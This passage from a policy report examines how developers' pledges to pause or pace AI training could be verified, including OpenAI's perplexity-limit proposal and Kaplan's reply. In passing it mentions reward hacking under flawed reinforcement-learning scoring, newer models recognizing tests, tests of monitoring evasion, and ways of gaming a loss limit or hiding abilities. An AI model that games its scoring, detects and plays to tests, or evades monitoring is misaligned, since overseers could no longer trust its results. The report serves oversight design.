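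| Protected hardware for testing models | Evaluators tested the right model | Basic versions expected soon | A government might break the protection; the tests themselves are immature |

Slow connections restrict training because chips must exchange huge amounts of data to train a model together, but only a little to answer text requests. For example, 128 chips with fast links to one another and a slow link to everything else could serve customers but could not contribute much to a large training run. The restriction would be less useful if a company had promised to pause reinforcement learning, because a model in that kind of training spends much of its time attempting tasks, which is similar to serving customers.

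Scher and Thiergart concluded that the vast majority of the mechanisms they studied needed years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for missing technology. Al Ramiah and colleagues build on the same list in their plan for a global "Compute Pause Button," adding identity checks on buyers and limits built into chips. They acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready, and they want an expert panel to keep revising the ceiling on training runs as algorithms improve.

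A limit on pretraining can miss progress that comes from other methods. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws in several countries assumed better models would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to methods that let a model reason for longer before answering.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, classify what a company uses its chips for. Their definition is meant to withstand attempts to relabel work, and they would rather count some harmless research as capabilities work than miss useful capabilities research. They ignore activities that need little computation. They prefer a narrower definition to the simplest rule, which would count everything a company does, so that companies can spend the rest of their computing power on safety. Anthropic's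 14-day wait needs a similar definition of capabilities activities.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring the models directly. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* presents his proposal along with the company's scores since GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

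log-perplexity = the average of −log(p) over the whole test text

Researchers also call this number the pretraining loss, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a 37 percent probability, if the loss uses natural logarithms. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40 percent. OpenAI's models began producing major mathematical results at about 0.76, or 47 percent.

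Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

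METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates how quickly the score is falling by fitting two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times faster. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer rate and almost three years at the older one. A limit at 0.70 could therefore stop developers within months or hardly affect them for years, depending on which rate continued.

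The acceleration does not by itself show that AI is improving its own training. OpenAI attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. Gw similarly thinks that two years of delayed human research, plus the chips accumulated in the meantime, could explain the jump. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord the concern that some of the jump might be a measurement artifact. Thezvi doubts it but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text. METR also plotted the scores by release date, so a company that held back a finished model for six months would appear to have made progress six months later than it did.

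Flat scores across releases do not show that a developer has paused pretraining. Thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. Scores would have been about as flat if OpenAI had stopped pretraining altogether, but it had not, and its models improved greatly in that period through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

Kaplan (2026) responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He praised OpenAI's openness and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as a limit, most importantly that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家 reports his figures for OpenAI's models, which compare loss with Anthropic's internal capability index.

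| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.

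Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, where flawed scoring can teach a model to get high scores instead of doing what people want. Anthropic's recent models with stronger pretraining have done better on its automated tests for misaligned behavior. On these tests, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. A limit that kept companies on smaller models might therefore make safety worse, although Kaplan cautions that the newer models are also better at recognizing tests.

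His objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed "perplexity and other measurements" and had himself listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this gap makes the proposal incomplete, not harmful. They would accept it as a first standard that companies could later extend to reinforcement learning, though they also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn them into a superhuman AI researcher.

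In a simple example of cheating from Larsen and colleagues, a company trains a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would then assign zero probability to any Z in the test text, making its perplexity infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this easily. Subtler versions might require the auditor to read the training code and data, then briefly retrain the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating if a company has a legitimate reason to train for something other than predicting the next token.

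A limit on models would also let companies keep discovering better training methods. They could use these all at once when the limit rose, or a rival could steal them sooner. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods too, but they think the limit would gain useful time even without that restriction.

Results are also hard to compare across companies. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, and models divide text into tokens differently, which affects per-token averages. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable but their heights are not. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would remove one difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test. They also want a third party to judge compliance,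 since Pachocki did not name a judge.

A published loss curve is weak evidence of compliance unless someone independent runs the test. The company chooses the test text and the models to include, so it could leave out the one that crossed the limit. Kaplan would combine several checks, including capability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, embedded auditors, and a wait before using new models to build their successors. These would be harder to satisfy with a single misleading number, but most also require outside access to unreleased models.

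### Which signals to look for

The best signal depends on what the company has promised. The ranking below is a judgment based on how hard each signal would be to fake and how directly it bears on the pledge. It assumes that evaluators can publish their conclusions even if they must keep the details secret.

| Pledge | Best signal | Second | Third | Weak on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause all training | Embedded evaluators' report based on computation logs | Inspectors' account of chip use across all data centers | Interviews with staff | No new release; lower power use |
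| Delay pretraining of one model | Evaluators' confirmation of when the run starts | Statements to investors | Interviews with staff | Flat loss curve; no new release |
| Pause reinforcement learning | Evaluators' report based on job logs | Interviews with staff | Incident reports that reveal a model still in training | Pretraining loss; chip counts |
| Keep a new model out of capability research | Independent check of internal access logs | Evaluators' review of research labeled as safety work | Interviews with staff | Staff reassignment |
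| Stay below a capability or loss limit | Independent tests on the company's actual models | Evaluators' check for unreported models | Inspected computation logs | The company's own scores |
| Limit a release to selected customers | Independent check of access records | Cloud provider's records | Reports from customers with and without access | The company's customer list |
| Withhold a model from the public | Attempts by ordinary customers to use it | Complaints from paying customers who cannot | The company's product list | Staff reassignment; power use |
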